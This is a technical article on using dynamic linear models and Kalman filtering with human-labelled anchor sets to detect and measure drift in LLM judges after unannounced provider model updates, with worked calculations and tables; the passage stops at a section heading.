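# Dynamic linear models for detecting drift in LLM judges across silent model updates

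## LLM judges, human-labelled anchors and unannounced model changes

An LLM judge (also called an automated grader or autograder) is a large language model that scores or ranks outputs, usually from another AI system, according to written instructions. A developer sends the judge one item, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer, with a scoring guide, and the judge returns a number. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge scores each interaction, a dashboard plots the rolling average, and a team gets an alert when the average falls.

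Under that arrangement, the team treats the judge as a fixed standard but often does not control it. The team's software sends requests through an interface, called an API, to a model on the provider's machines, and the provider can alter or replace that model.

Older essay-scoring software predicts human ratings from features of the text. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model scoring from a prompt has no explicit connection to human ratings unless someone fine-tunes it on them. The paper therefore recommends that testing organisations compare the model's scores with human ratings at the start and continue to do so. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a noisy measuring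 instrument. In its demonstrations on business texts, seemingly minor choices such as the phrasing of the prompt or the choice of model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points.

In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-service chatbot, and an LLM judge scores its replies from 1 to 5. The daily average stays near 4.1 throughout March, then drops to 3.7 on 3 April and remains there. The shop has changed nothing, and its customers are asking the same kinds of questions. But the company that hosts the judge has replaced the model without changing its name, and the new model takes one point off any reply that does not end with an offer of further help. Four replies in ten lack such an offer, so the average falls by 0.4. A team that trusts the scores may roll back a good chatbot. Li also describes the opposite mistake, in which the team dismisses the alarm as "just the judge" and ships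 a real decline in quality.

### Four things that can change

A fall from 4.1 to 3.7 has several possible causes, and a fourth kind of change does not show on the dashboard at all.

- The system being graded. The chatbot's replies really did get worse, and the dashboard is right.
- The judge. The replies are as good as before, and the judge scores them differently.
- The mix of items. Suppose replies about delivery average 4.3 and replies about billing average 3.5. If billing goes from a quarter of all questions to three quarters, the overall average goes from 4.1 to 3.7, although neither the chatbot nor the judge has changed.
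- The human standard. The shop's managers decide that friendly but vague replies no longer deserve a 4. The judge still follows its old instructions, so the dashboard stays at 4.1 while people would now give the same replies 3.7.

Drift here means a change over time in how a judge's scores relate to human labels on the same items, whether gradual or sudden. A step change is drift that happens all at once, as when one model version replaces another. A silent update is an unannounced change that the provider makes to the model or how it is served, without changing the model's name.

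### Why fixed items isolate the judge

The remedy that Li and others build on is an anchor set: a fixed collection of items with frozen human labels that the judge scores again and again. In Li's design the team sets the anchors aside before monitoring begins. At regular intervals in the stream of live items, the software draws one anchor at random and sends it to the current judge. If *h*(*a*) is the human label of anchor *a* and *y*ₜ(*a*) is the score the judge gives it at time *t*, the quantity to watch is the gap

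*g*ₜ = *y*ₜ(*a*) − *h*(*a*).

The item and its human label stay fixed, so apart from random variation, only a change in the judge can change the gap between its score and the label. Suppose the shop had kept 50 old replies with an average human label of 4.0, and the judge's average score for them fell from 4.1 in March to 3.7 in April. Neither a worse chatbot nor a surge in billing questions could have caused the drop, because the same 50 replies were scored both months.

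The idea is older than LLM judges. Casabianca and colleagues at the testing organisation ETS describe how managers of human essay raters can track each rater's accuracy by mixing exemplar responses, with scores already agreed by experts, into the ordinary workload.

A moving gap points to a change in the judge, but "the judge" means everything between the item and the score, including the scoring prompt, so the team's own edits will also move the gap. The judge can also change without moving the gap, for example if a new model is harsher only on replies in Spanish and all the anchors are in English. Finally, frozen labels reflect the human standard at the time of labelling. If that standard has since shifted, the judge will look stable on the anchors while matching an outdated standard, and only fresh human labelling can reveal the problem.

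### Offset, slope and the calibration line

The average gap is a crude summary, because a judge can change in ways that leave the average alone. A calibration line holds more information. It is the straight-line relation between human labels and judge scores:

judge score = offset + slope × human label.

The table gives five invented anchors, the scores a judge gave them in January, and two ways the judge might have changed by April. The last two rows give the offset and slope of the least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the five points. The offset is the line's height where the human label is zero, and the slope is how many points the judge's score rises when the human label rises by one.

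| Anchor | Human label | January | April, if stricter | April, if compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 3 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 4 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| E | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Offset | | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Slope | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The stricter judge scores every item half a point lower, so its slope stays at 0.8 and its offset falls from 0.8 to 0.3. Severity usually means how far a judge's average score is below the human average on the same items, and leniency means how far it is above. This judge was lenient by 0.2 points in January, and the stricter April version is severe by 0.3.

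The compressed judge has the same average as in January, so a monitor that follows only the average gap, as Li's does, would not react to it. Yet the change matters. An improvement that people would rate at one full point used to add 0.8 to the judge's score and now adds 0.5, so a real gain in the product looks smaller than it is. (The offset has also more than doubled, although the judge is no more generous overall. That is a side effect of measuring the offset at a label of zero, which is off the scale. Subtracting the average human label from every label first removes it.)

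A team that knows the line can also invert it to estimate the human label from a judge score. In January, a judge score of 4.0 corresponded to a human label of (4.0 − 0.8) / 0.8 = 4.0. With the stricter judge, the same score corresponds to (4.0 − 0.3) / 0.8, or about 4.6. The team can therefore use an estimate of the current line to detect a change, measure its size and correct for it. This assumes that a straight line fits. If it doesn't, a calibration curve describes the relation instead.

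### What is known about models changing under users

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the problem widely known with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a study of models that answer questions. They put the same questions to two versions of each model, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one from March 2023 and one from June. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 had stopped working through the steps the prompt asked for. Its average response was 4 characters long, down from 638, and it answered "composite" for 99.7% of the numbers, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half are prime.

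The result is now old, and it applies to judges only by analogy because neither model was grading anything. OpenAI's API also offered both versions at once, so the comparison was between two known snapshots. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT more closely, running the same questions from 21 benchmarks monthly and daily. Chen and colleagues summarise its findings as small shifts, most below 5%.

Later work comes closer to testing silent updates. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through one API model name that the provider can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The same paper notes that in the 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, one version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked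 the same thing again. Any method for detecting drift has to distinguish a real change from this background variation, and *A Calibrated Instrument* criticises all of these earlier studies for not stating the smallest change they could have detected.

### Snapshots, movable names and retirement

The obvious defence is to pin the judge by requesting a model name that always refers to the same version, called a snapshot. Snapshot names often include a date. An alias instead refers to whatever version the provider currently chooses. Google Cloud, for instance, offers "auto-updated" aliases that switch to each new stable Gemini model as it appears.

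How much a pinned name guarantees depends on the provider. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID stay fixed for the life of that ID. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, this also applies to names without a date, whereas the short aliases of some earlier models could be switched to a different version. The guarantee does not cover the systems around the model, and Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour under an unchanged ID. An anchor set would have to detect small shifts of this sort, which have no announced date.

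Google can send a request for a specific model version to a different model. The September 2025 version of Google's *Gemini models* advised most production apps to use a specific stable model and said that stable models "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing gemini-3.7-flash, Google withdrew it and began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash. Google also withdrew gemini-3.5-flash and redirected requests for it to gemini-3.6-flash. On 18 September, Google had told existing users of the Gemini 2.5 models that it would keep those models available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, records that requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December.

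Google announced these changes, so they are not strictly silent updates. But requests to the old model name still succeed, so a team that missed the notice will see different scores on its dashboard without knowing why.

When OpenAI or Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail after the final date. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants such as chat versions, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Two snapshots that a team might have pinned in 2025, o3-2025-04-16 and gpt-5-2025-08-07, shut down on 11 December 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. Its Sonnet 4.5 snapshot, dated 29 September 2025, stopped working on 30 November 2026. A pinned judge can therefore last little more than a year before the team must replace it. Anthropic lists the loss of models that researchers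 need for comparative studies as one of the drawbacks of retiring them.

When a provider announces a model's retirement, the team can compare the old and new judges directly while both are available. It can have each judge score every anchor, fit a calibration line for each, and take the difference, without modelling gradual change. Tracking over time is useful when nobody knows the date of the change, or when nobody noticed it until the old judge was gone.

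Users have also lost one way to control a judge's randomness. Chen and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.1 to reduce noise. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026, and the 21 October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects it.

### The question and the evidence

One proposed way to track a judge across these changes is a dynamic linear model, a regression whose coefficients move over time by Gaussian steps and are re-estimated with each new observation. Here the coefficients are the offset and slope of the calibration line, and the observations are the judge's scores on the anchors. The question is how well such a model can detect and measure drift in an LLM judge.

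The answer depends on three assumptions, and what is already known about judges gives some reason to doubt each of them.

1. Change is slow. The line moves by small steps between one observation and the next. A provider that swaps one model for another moves it in a single jump.
2. Errors are Gaussian. The scores scatter around the line in a bell shape. Many judges can return only whole numbers from 1 to 5, and an excellent answer cannot score above 5.
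3. Noise is independent. The error in one score carries no information about the error in the next. But the same anchors come round again and again, and a judge may misread the same item in the same way each time. In the table, anchor D lies half a point below the line in January and half a point below the stricter judge's line in April.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published trial of a dynamic linear model on an LLM judge's anchor scores. Much of the research on judges treats their errors as fixed and tries to correct for them. Li's detector is an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, which a team can check at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. Li knew of no earlier work that had used an e-process with human-labelled anchors to detect drift in a judge. The evidence on using dynamic linear models for this purpose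 is therefore indirect. It comes from the models' mathematical theory, repeated queries to an unchanged judge, comparisons of successive judge versions on the same items, trials of rival detectors such as Li's, and records from deployed systems and from human raters, whose severity also changes over time.

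## The dynamic linear model of a changing calibration line

Ordinary regression fits a single calibration line to all the anchor scores a team has collected. If the provider replaced the judge in April, that line blends the old judge with the new one and describes neither. A dynamic linear model avoids this by letting the line move between rounds of scoring. *Introduction to the DLM* (West and Harrison, 1989) and the later chapters of their textbook *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* give the standard account. *Local Level Model* (Koopman, 2016) derives the simplest case step by step, following the textbook Koopman wrote with James Durbin.

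*A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (Rivers and Boone, 2014) applied the model to a microwave radiometer, whose readings drift while the references it measures stay the same. The same equations apply to an LLM judge, with the judge in place of the radiometer and the anchors in place of the references.

### The two equations

The observation equation describes one score:

*y*ₜ = αₜ + βₜ*x*ₜ + *v*ₜ

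The state equation describes how the line moves:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + (step in the offset)
βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + (step in the slope)

The symbols mean the following.

- *y*ₜ is the score the judge gives to an anchor at time *t*.
- *x*ₜ is that anchor's human label minus the average human label of the whole anchor set.
- αₜ is the offset at time *t*. Because *x* is zero for an anchor of average quality, αₜ is the score to expect for such an anchor. For the January judge in the earlier table it is 3.2.
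- βₜ is the slope at time *t*.
- *v*ₜ is noise in the single score, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance *V*.
- The two steps are also Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances, collected in *W*, set how far the line usually moves between rounds.

The model assumes that these random terms are independent of one another and over time. If the judge scores fifty anchors in one batch, the fifty observation equations share the same αₜ and βₜ. Setting *W* to zero reduces the model to ordinary regression.

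Because the steps have mean zero, the best guess for next week's line is this week's line. The model doesn't assume that a judge will tend to become harsher or more generous. That seems right, since there is little reason to expect one provider's successive updates to shift scores in the same direction.

### One update, with numbers

The model keeps a best estimate of the line's current offset and slope, written *m*, and a 2 × 2 table *C* of their variances and covariance. The Kalman filter updates both with each new score. Rivers and Boone, who take the filter from West and Harrison, give it in the same form as the textbook *Dynamic Linear Models with R* by Petris, Petrone and Campagnoli (2007).

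Suppose last week's estimates were an offset of 3.2 (variance 0.03) and a slope of 0.8 (variance 0.008). The step variances are 0.01 and 0.002, and the noise variance *V* is 0.25. The next anchor has a human label of 5, two points above the average, so *x* = 2. *F* is the pair (1, *x*).

1. **Prior.** The line may have moved since last week, so the estimates stay where they were and the uncertainty grows: *R* = *C* + *W*. The variances become 0.04 and 0.01.
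2. **Forecast.** The predicted score is *f* = 3.2 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.8. Its variance is *Q* = *FRF*′ + *V*, here 0.04 + 2² × 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.33.
3. **Forecast error.** The judge returns 4.2, so *e* = *y* − *f* = −0.6.
4. **Gain.** The gain is the fraction of the forecast error that the filter adds to each estimate: *A* = *RF*′/*Q*. For the offset it is 0.04/0.33 = 0.12, and for the slope 2 × 0.01/0.33 = 0.06.
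5. **Posterior.** The new estimates are the old ones plus *Ae*: an offset of 3.13 and a slope of 0.76. The new variances come from *C* = *R* − *AQA*′ and are 0.035 and 0.009.

The filter has moved both numbers because one low score on a good answer is ambiguous. The judge may have become stricter with everything, or it may have compressed its scores towards the middle. An anchor from the other end of the scale helps to distinguish the two. For an anchor with a human label of 1, *x* = −2 and the forecast is 3.13 − 2 × 0.76, or 1.6. If the judge gives it 1.0, the offset falls further, to 3.05, and the slope returns to 0.80, which suggests a stricter judge. If the judge gives it 2.2, the offset goes back to 3.20 and the slope drops to 0.73, which suggests compression.

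The filter needs only the current *m* and *C*, not the old scores, though a team will want to keep those for other purposes. The formulas for *R*, *Q*, *A* and *C* do not use the scores, so a team that has chosen *V*, *W* and a set of anchors can calculate how precisely it will be able to track the judge before making any calls.

### How much weight a new score gets in the long run

Petris and colleagues illustrate the difference between a fixed and a moving quantity with a castaway who estimates the distance to the coast. On an island the distance never changes, so the castaway can average all the sightings, and the *n*-th sighting gets a weight of roughly 1/*n*. In a drifting lifeboat old sightings go out of date, so the weight of a new one must not shrink toward zero. Ordinary regression assumes that the judge, like the island, stays fixed. After a year of weekly readings, it would give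 the next reading a weight of about 1/53, and a recent change in the judge would take a very long time to show.

The local-level model, which has an offset and no slope, makes the long-run weight easy to calculate. Let *y*ₜ be the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels, let *V* be the noise variance of that average, and let *W* be the step variance of its true level. One update then consists of

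*R* = *C* + *W*,  *A* = *R*/(*R* + *V*),  new *C* = *AV*.

After enough updates the gain stops changing. At that point the old *C* is also *AV*, so *R* = *AV* + *W*. Write *r* for *W*/*V*, the step variance over the noise variance. Substituting *R* into the formula for the gain and dividing through by *V* gives

*A* = (*A* + *r*)/(*A* + *r* + 1).

Multiplying out leaves *A*² + *rA* − *r* = 0, and the positive root is

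*A* = (−*r* + √(*r*² + 4*r*))/2.

Petris and colleagues give the same result in a different arrangement and credit it to West and Harrison. They estimated *V* = 15,100 and *W* = 1,468 for a century of annual flows of the Nile. With these values, the formula gives a gain of 0.267 and a final variance of 0.267 × 15,100, or about 4,031, which matches the software output they published.

Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 1000. The weekly average gap has a noise variance of 100, as it would with fifty anchors whose scores each had independent noise with a standard deviation of about 71. The true gap changes each week by a random step with variance 1. Then *r* = 0.01 and the steady gain is 0.095. The posterior variance is 9.5, so the standard deviation of the estimated gap is 3.1 points. The forecast variance is 9.5 + 1 + 100 = 110.5, so the forecast standard deviation is 10.5 points. If the filter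 predicts a gap of −20 and the reading is −41, the error is twice the forecast standard deviation, but the estimate moves by only 2 points, to −22.

If a team starts with no idea of the judge's level, the weight on each new reading starts at nearly 1 and falls toward this gain. It is 0.50 for the second reading, 0.13 for the tenth and 0.099 for the twentieth. After that, more history does not improve the estimate, and the 95% interval for the current gap stays at about ±6 points. More anchors do improve it, but slowly. Doubling them halves *V* and lowers the standard deviation from 3.1 to 2.6, and using sixteen times as many lowers it to 1.4.

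The table keeps *V* at 100 and varies the assumed weekly step.

| Typical weekly step (√*W*) | Steady gain | Posterior standard deviation | Forecast standard deviation | Weight on the latest four readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.095 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 6.2 | 12.8 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 7.9 | 16.2 | 98% |

The last column follows from a property that Koopman derives. The filtered estimate is a weighted average of all past readings, and in the steady state each weight is 1 − *A* times the weight of the reading after it. Forecasters call this average exponential smoothing and used it long before anyone justified it with a model. The dynamic linear model adds the standard deviations, which are correct if its assumptions hold.

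### Choosing the step variance

Everything in that table depends on *W*, which is hard to know. *Discounting*, a set of lecture notes from Durham University, calls it the most difficult quantity to elicit in practice. In principle the team can estimate it from the data by choosing the *V* and *W* that make the observed series most probable. Petris and colleagues did this for 87 years of rainfall at Lake Superior and got *V* = 9.47 with a standard error of 1.51, and *W* = 0.121 with a standard error of 0.103. The ratio of *W* to *V* is 0.013, close to that of the invented judge, and the standard error of *W* is almost as large as *W*. A team with weekly readings would need twenty months to collect as many data points, and would still be unsure whether its judge drifts at all.

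Precision in *W* matters less than this suggests, because for small *r* the gain is roughly the square root of *r*. Lopes (2026), in *Dynamic model*, simulated 100 observations with true variances of 1.0 for the noise and 0.5 for the steps, and estimated them as 0.87 and 0.63. The estimated ratio is almost 50% too high, but it implies a steady gain of 0.56, close to the correct 0.50. A hundredfold error, like the difference between the first two rows of the table, would still change the gain substantially.

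A common shortcut replaces *W* with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast old data lose weight. The prior step becomes *R* = *C*/δ, which is equivalent to setting *W* = *C*(1 − δ)/δ, so uncertainty grows by a fixed percentage at each update. In the local-level model, the steady gain is then 1 − δ. The invented judge's gain of 0.095 corresponds to δ = 0.905, and the usual range of 0.9 to 0.99 corresponds to gains from 0.1 down to 0.01. About half the weight falls on the latest seven readings at δ = 0.9 and on the latest 69 at δ = 0.99. The offset and slope can have separate discount factors, which is useful if the team expects judges' severity to change more often than the spread of their scores.

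When fifty anchors arrive in one batch, the team should apply the discount once for the batch. Applying it before every anchor would inflate the uncertainty fifty times instead of once, so the first anchors would have little weight in the estimate by the end of the batch.

A team can choose δ by running several values over past data and comparing the forecast errors. On the Lake Superior series, Petris and colleagues found the smallest mean absolute error, 2.86 inches, at δ = 0.9. The error was 3.02 inches with no forgetting (δ = 1) and 2.94 inches at δ = 0.7. These differences are small, so this kind of comparison can do little more than rule out extreme values.

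Rivers and Boone instead built slow change into the prior. They tied the step variances to the spread of the references, so that a single number sets the variances for both coefficients, and required that number to be smaller than the noise variance. Under that constraint *r* is below 1 for each batch of references, and the steady gain cannot exceed 0.62. This may suit a radiometer, but a provider can swap an LLM judge overnight, and the constraint rules out in advance the possibility that the estimate should then rest on the newest batch alone.

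The same value of *W* can also describe different patterns of movement. Suppose one judge moves by about 1 point every week, while another stays still until its provider replaces it, about once in a hundred weeks, with a version about 10 points harsher or more generous. Both have a step variance of 1 per week on average, so the filter treats them identically and gives every reading a weight of 0.095. That weight is sensible for the first judge but far too low for the second in the week after it jumps. A team that knows the date of a change can raise *W* for that date alone, but it won't have the date of a silent update. Petris and colleagues raised *W* for the construction of a dam on the Nile, and their forecasts reached the river's new level by 1900 instead of about 1907.

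### Unknown noise and irregular gaps

The noise variance *V* is usually unknown too. The standard Bayesian treatment expresses every variance in the model as a multiple of *V*, places a gamma distribution on 1/*V* and updates it with each forecast error. In effect, the estimate of *V* is a running average of squared forecast errors, each divided by its expected size as a multiple of *V*. The gain stays the same because it depends only on ratios of variances. The intervals change because forecasts now follow a Student-t distribution, which has fatter tails than a Gaussian when there is little data. In the Lake Superior example, the prior has four degrees of freedom and each reading adds one.

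The estimate of *V* depends on how much movement the model allows. For Lake Superior, the final estimate was 8.4 with δ = 0.7 and 12.0 with δ = 1. With δ = 1 the level cannot move, so the model counts real movement as noise. If a team sets δ too high for its judge, the forecast intervals will be too wide and changes in the judge will look unremarkable.

A replacement judge may also be more or less noisy than the old one. For this case, Petris and colleagues describe a second discount factor, which shrinks both parameters of the gamma distribution by the same proportion before each update. This leaves the current estimate of 1/*V* unchanged but increases the uncertainty around it.

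Teams rarely score anchors on a perfect schedule. They skip weeks, run out of budget or add an extra batch after a complaint. The filter handles this easily, and *Forecasting with Unobserved Components Time Series Models* (Harvey, 2006) lists missing observations among the irregularities that this form of model can handle. If *k* weeks pass without a reading, the filter skips the forecast-error and posterior steps and adds *W* for each week, so that *R* = *C* + *kW*. For the invented judge, a gap of twelve weeks raises *R* from 10.5 to 21.5 and the weight on the next reading from 0.095 to 0.18.

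Discounting needs more care here, because dividing by δ once for each missing week makes the uncertainty grow exponentially. With δ = 0.905, *R* would reach about 32 after twelve weeks and about 1,700 after a year. The correct figure for a year under a constant step variance is 61.5. *Discounting* gives the usual remedy, which is to calculate the *W* that δ implies for one week ahead and add it for every week of the gap.

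### Filtering and smoothing

The estimates so far use only the readings up to the present. That is filtering, and it is all a live dashboard can do. Smoothing goes back afterwards and re-estimates the line at each past date from the whole series, including the readings that came later. The calculation starts from the latest estimate and works backwards. In the local-level model, the smoothed estimate for week *t* is

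(1 − *B*) × (filtered estimate for week *t*) + *B* × (smoothed estimate for week *t* + 1),

where *B* = *C*/(*C* + *W*), as Lopes sets out.

For the invented judge, *B* is 0.905. In the middle of a long series, smoothing reduces the posterior standard deviation from 3.1 points to 2.2. The improvement is comparable on the Nile data, where the filtered variance at the fiftieth year is 4,031 and the smoothed variance is 2,326. For the latest reading, the filtered and smoothed variances are equal because there are no later readings to use.

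A team would use the filter to decide whether this week's dashboard is trustworthy, and the smoother to correct a quarter's scores for a report. The smoother is less suited to finding the day a provider replaced the judge. It assumes gradual change both forward and backward in time, so it spreads a sudden change over the weeks before and after.

### Judge on human, or human on judge

The observation equation predicts the judge's score from the human label. Many published methods for correcting judges do the reverse. For example, *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) fits a static Bayesian line that predicts the reference rating from the judge's score. Statisticians have long argued over the same choice for physical instruments. Rivers and Boone recount that Eisenhart proposed in 1939 to regress the instrument's reading on the reference value and then invert the line, which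 became known as the classical method. In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed the "inverse" method, which regresses the reference value directly on the instrument's reading, and found in simulations that it had a lower mean squared error than the classical method. Critics objected that the inverse method is biased.

The two lines differ whenever the scores don't fall exactly on a line. For the January judge in the earlier table, the classical slope is 0.8, so inverting it adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 points of human label for each point of judge score. The inverse method, which regresses human label on judge score, gives 1.18. For a judge score of 2.0, the classical estimate is 1.5 and the inverse estimate is 1.6. The inverse method pulls its estimates towards the average, which is correct for a noisy score if the item comes from the same population as the anchors, because an unusually low score is partly due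 to chance.

For tracking drift, though, the judge should be on the left-hand side. The human labels are fixed and the judge's scores vary, so the offset and slope describe the judge alone. The inverse slope mixes in other things. If *s*² is the variance of the human labels, it equals

β*s*²/(β²*s*² + *V*).

In January β is 0.8, *s*² is 2 and *V* is 0.08, which gives an inverse slope of 1.18. If an update makes the judge noisier, raising *V* to 0.5, but leaves its calibration line unchanged, the inverse slope falls to 0.90. A team tracking the inverse slope would conclude that the judge had changed how it spreads its scores, when it had only become less consistent. Replacing some anchors so that *s*² changes would have a similar effect.

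The same formula lets a team track the calibration line in one direction and correct scores in the other. The team runs the filter on judge scores, takes the current α, β and *V*, and calculates the inverse slope from them and the spread of human labels it expects among live items. Rivers and Boone's fully Bayesian version takes a similar approach by placing a normal prior on the unknown reference value, which pulls each estimate towards the average.

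Both methods fail when the judge barely responds to quality. The classical method divides by β, so a slope near zero produces wild estimates. Morandi suggests monitoring the inverse slope and, once much of its probability lies below about 0.3, examining the judge's prompt instead of correcting its scores. However, Morandi treats the line as static, which assumes that neither the judge nor the human raters change after the team has collected its anchors. Morandi calls a violation of that assumption the primary failure in production.

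Some methods described as "streaming" also assume that the judge doesn't change. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) corrects a judge by matching the distribution of its scores to the distribution of human scores, so that the judge's 30th percentile, for example, becomes the human 30th percentile. The method updates its running counts with each labelled example but never down-weights older ones. Its estimates keep improving while the judge's weights stay frozen, but after a replacement, each of the old judge's scores would still count as much as each of the new one's. A dynamic linear model gives up some precision on an unchanged judge to avoid this.

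### Noise in the human labels

Rivers and Boone assume that the reference values carry negligible error. That is reasonable for a laboratory reference and doubtful for a human label, since two raters often disagree about the same reply. The consequence is easy to derive. Let *q* be the quality that a very large panel of raters would agree on, and let the frozen label be *h* = *q* + *u*, where *u* is the error of the few raters who actually labelled the item. Assume *u* is unrelated to *q* and to the judge's own errors. The judge responds to *q*:

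*y* = α + β*q* + *v*.

The slope of a regression on *h* is the covariance of *y* and *h* divided by the variance of *h*. The covariance is β × var(*q*), because *u* and *v* are unrelated to anything else. The variance of *h* is var(*q*) + var(*u*). So the estimated slope is λβ, with

λ = var(*q*)/(var(*q*) + var(*u*)).

This factor, called the reliability of the labels, lies between 0 and 1. It has no time subscript because the same label errors are present in every round, so noise shrinks the slope and every change in the slope by the same factor. If λ = 0.8 and an update takes the true slope from 0.8 to 0.5, the filter's estimate will settle at 0.64 before the update and 0.40 after it. The estimated fall is then 0.24, when the true fall is 0.30, but the proportional fall of 37.5% is correct.

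Noisy labels therefore make drift in the slope harder to see but do not create it, as long as the labels stay frozen. Relabelling the anchors can create apparent drift. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and one rater's error has a variance of 0.5, so λ is 0.67. If the team averages three raters to improve its anchors, λ rises to 0.86, and a judge's slope appears to rise from 0.53 to 0.69 even though its true slope stays at 0.8. A team that relabels should recompute the earlier slopes with the new labels before comparing them with later ones, which requires having kept the judge's old scores for each anchor.

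When every round uses the whole anchor set, the label errors add the same constant each time, so they don't distort the measured changes in the offset. When the software draws one anchor at a time, as in Li's design, the label error depends on which anchor is drawn. The same error recurs whenever that anchor is drawn again, which violates the assumption of independent noise.

### Which anchors determine the slope

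If every anchor had the same human label, no amount of scoring could identify the slope. *Discounting* makes the general point that when observations only ever show the sum of two coefficients, one can rise while the other falls by the same amount, and no data will reveal it. Anchors that are all labeled 4 out of 5, for example, show the calibration line's height at 4 but not its slope.

A wider spread of labels gives a more precise estimate of the slope. With independent noise, the standard error of the slope estimated from one batch is √*V* divided by the square root of the sum of squared *x* values. The table shows this standard error for fifty anchors and *V* = 0.25.

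| Human labels of the fifty anchors | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| All 4 | cannot be estimated |
| Half 3.5, half 4.5 | 0.14 |
| Ten each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 0.05 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0.035 |

A fall in the slope from 0.8 to 0.5 is about two standard errors in the second row and six in the third, so the same number of judge calls can give very different power to detect compression. Putting all anchors at the extremes gives the smallest standard error but leaves no anchors in the middle to show whether the line bends. *Dynamic Bayesian Nonlinear Calibration* (2014) extends the radiometer approach to curved relations, and fitting a curve requires anchors in the middle of the range.

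A random sample of live traffic will seldom have this spread. If most of a chatbot's replies deserve a 4 or a 5, the team has to search for bad ones or write them. Choosing anchors by human label does not bias a regression of judge on human, but it does bias the inverse regression, and Morandi warns that over-sampling one end of the judge's scores distorts the slope there. So the regression direction that suits tracking also lets a team choose its anchors deliberately.

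Many judges score each reply on several rubrics, such as accuracy, tone and completeness, and a team may have only a handful of labelled anchors for each. Morandi describes the slope for a lone rubric with five anchors as essentially unconstrained. Partial pooling addresses this by treating the rubrics' slopes as draws from a common distribution and pulling each estimate towards the common mean. The weight on a rubric's own data is τ²/(τ² + *se*²), where τ is the standard deviation of true slopes across rubrics and *se* is the standard error of that rubric's slope. With five anchors labelled 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and again with *V* = 0.25, the standard error is 0.35. If τ is 0.1, the rubric's own data get a weight of only 7%, so if that rubric alone gives an estimate of 0.3 and the common mean is 0.8, the pooled estimate is 0.76.

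Morandi pools static lines. A dynamic model can also pool the lines' movements by giving all rubrics a shared step at each time and each rubric a smaller step of its own. With ten rubrics of five anchors each, all fifty anchors then provide evidence about any change the rubrics have in common. This should work well when a new model is harsher on every rubric. If the new model is harsher only about tone, the pooled estimate will attribute part of that change to the other nine rubrics and understate the change in tone scores.

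## How the model raises an alarm and what it does after a sudden change

A Kalman filter updates its estimate of the calibration line after every reading, whether or not the judge has changed. It has no built-in alarm, so a team that wants one must add a rule for deciding when the forecast errors are too large, or mostly in one direction for too long, to be due to chance.

A good estimate of today's gap gives recent readings a lot of weight so that it keeps up with the judge. But detecting a change requires a stable record of how the judge used to behave, so that new readings stand out against it.

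Sometimes a team needs only the estimate. Suppose it can tolerate a gap of up to 20 points in either direction on the 0–1000 scale, and the filter estimates the gap at −14 with a standard deviation of 3.1. The probability that the gap is beyond −20 is about 3%, so the team can leave the judge alone. But that probability is correct only if the judge has been changing in small Gaussian steps.

### A jump that looks like a slide

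Return to the invented judge with a gain of 0.095 and a forecast standard deviation of 10.5 points, and suppose its provider swaps in a version that scores everything 133 points lower. (Shifts of this size, and of the 19 points used below, have turned up in experiments that gave the same items to successive judge versions.)

The first reading after the swap misses its forecast by 12.7 standard deviations. Nobody who looked at that number could overlook it. Yet the estimate moves by only 0.095 × 133, or about 13 points. Each later reading closes 9.5% of the distance that remains, so after *k* weeks the filter has absorbed

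1 − (1 − *A*)ᵏ

of the step, which is 39% after five weeks and 63% after ten. A chart of the estimate shows a judge that became steadily harsher over several months. That slide never happened.

The width of the intervals does not depend on the scores, so they do not widen when the estimate is wrong. Five weeks after the swap, the estimate is off by 81 points, but its 95% interval is still ±6 points.

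Estimating the noise variance *V* from the data helps a little, but it does so by treating the jump as noise. If the estimate rests on the equivalent of fifty earlier readings, the first error after the jump multiplies it by about four. This doubles the width of the intervals and makes the next few errors look less surprising than they should. In a long series, smoothing would place 48% of the drop before the swap.

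### The Bayes-factor monitor

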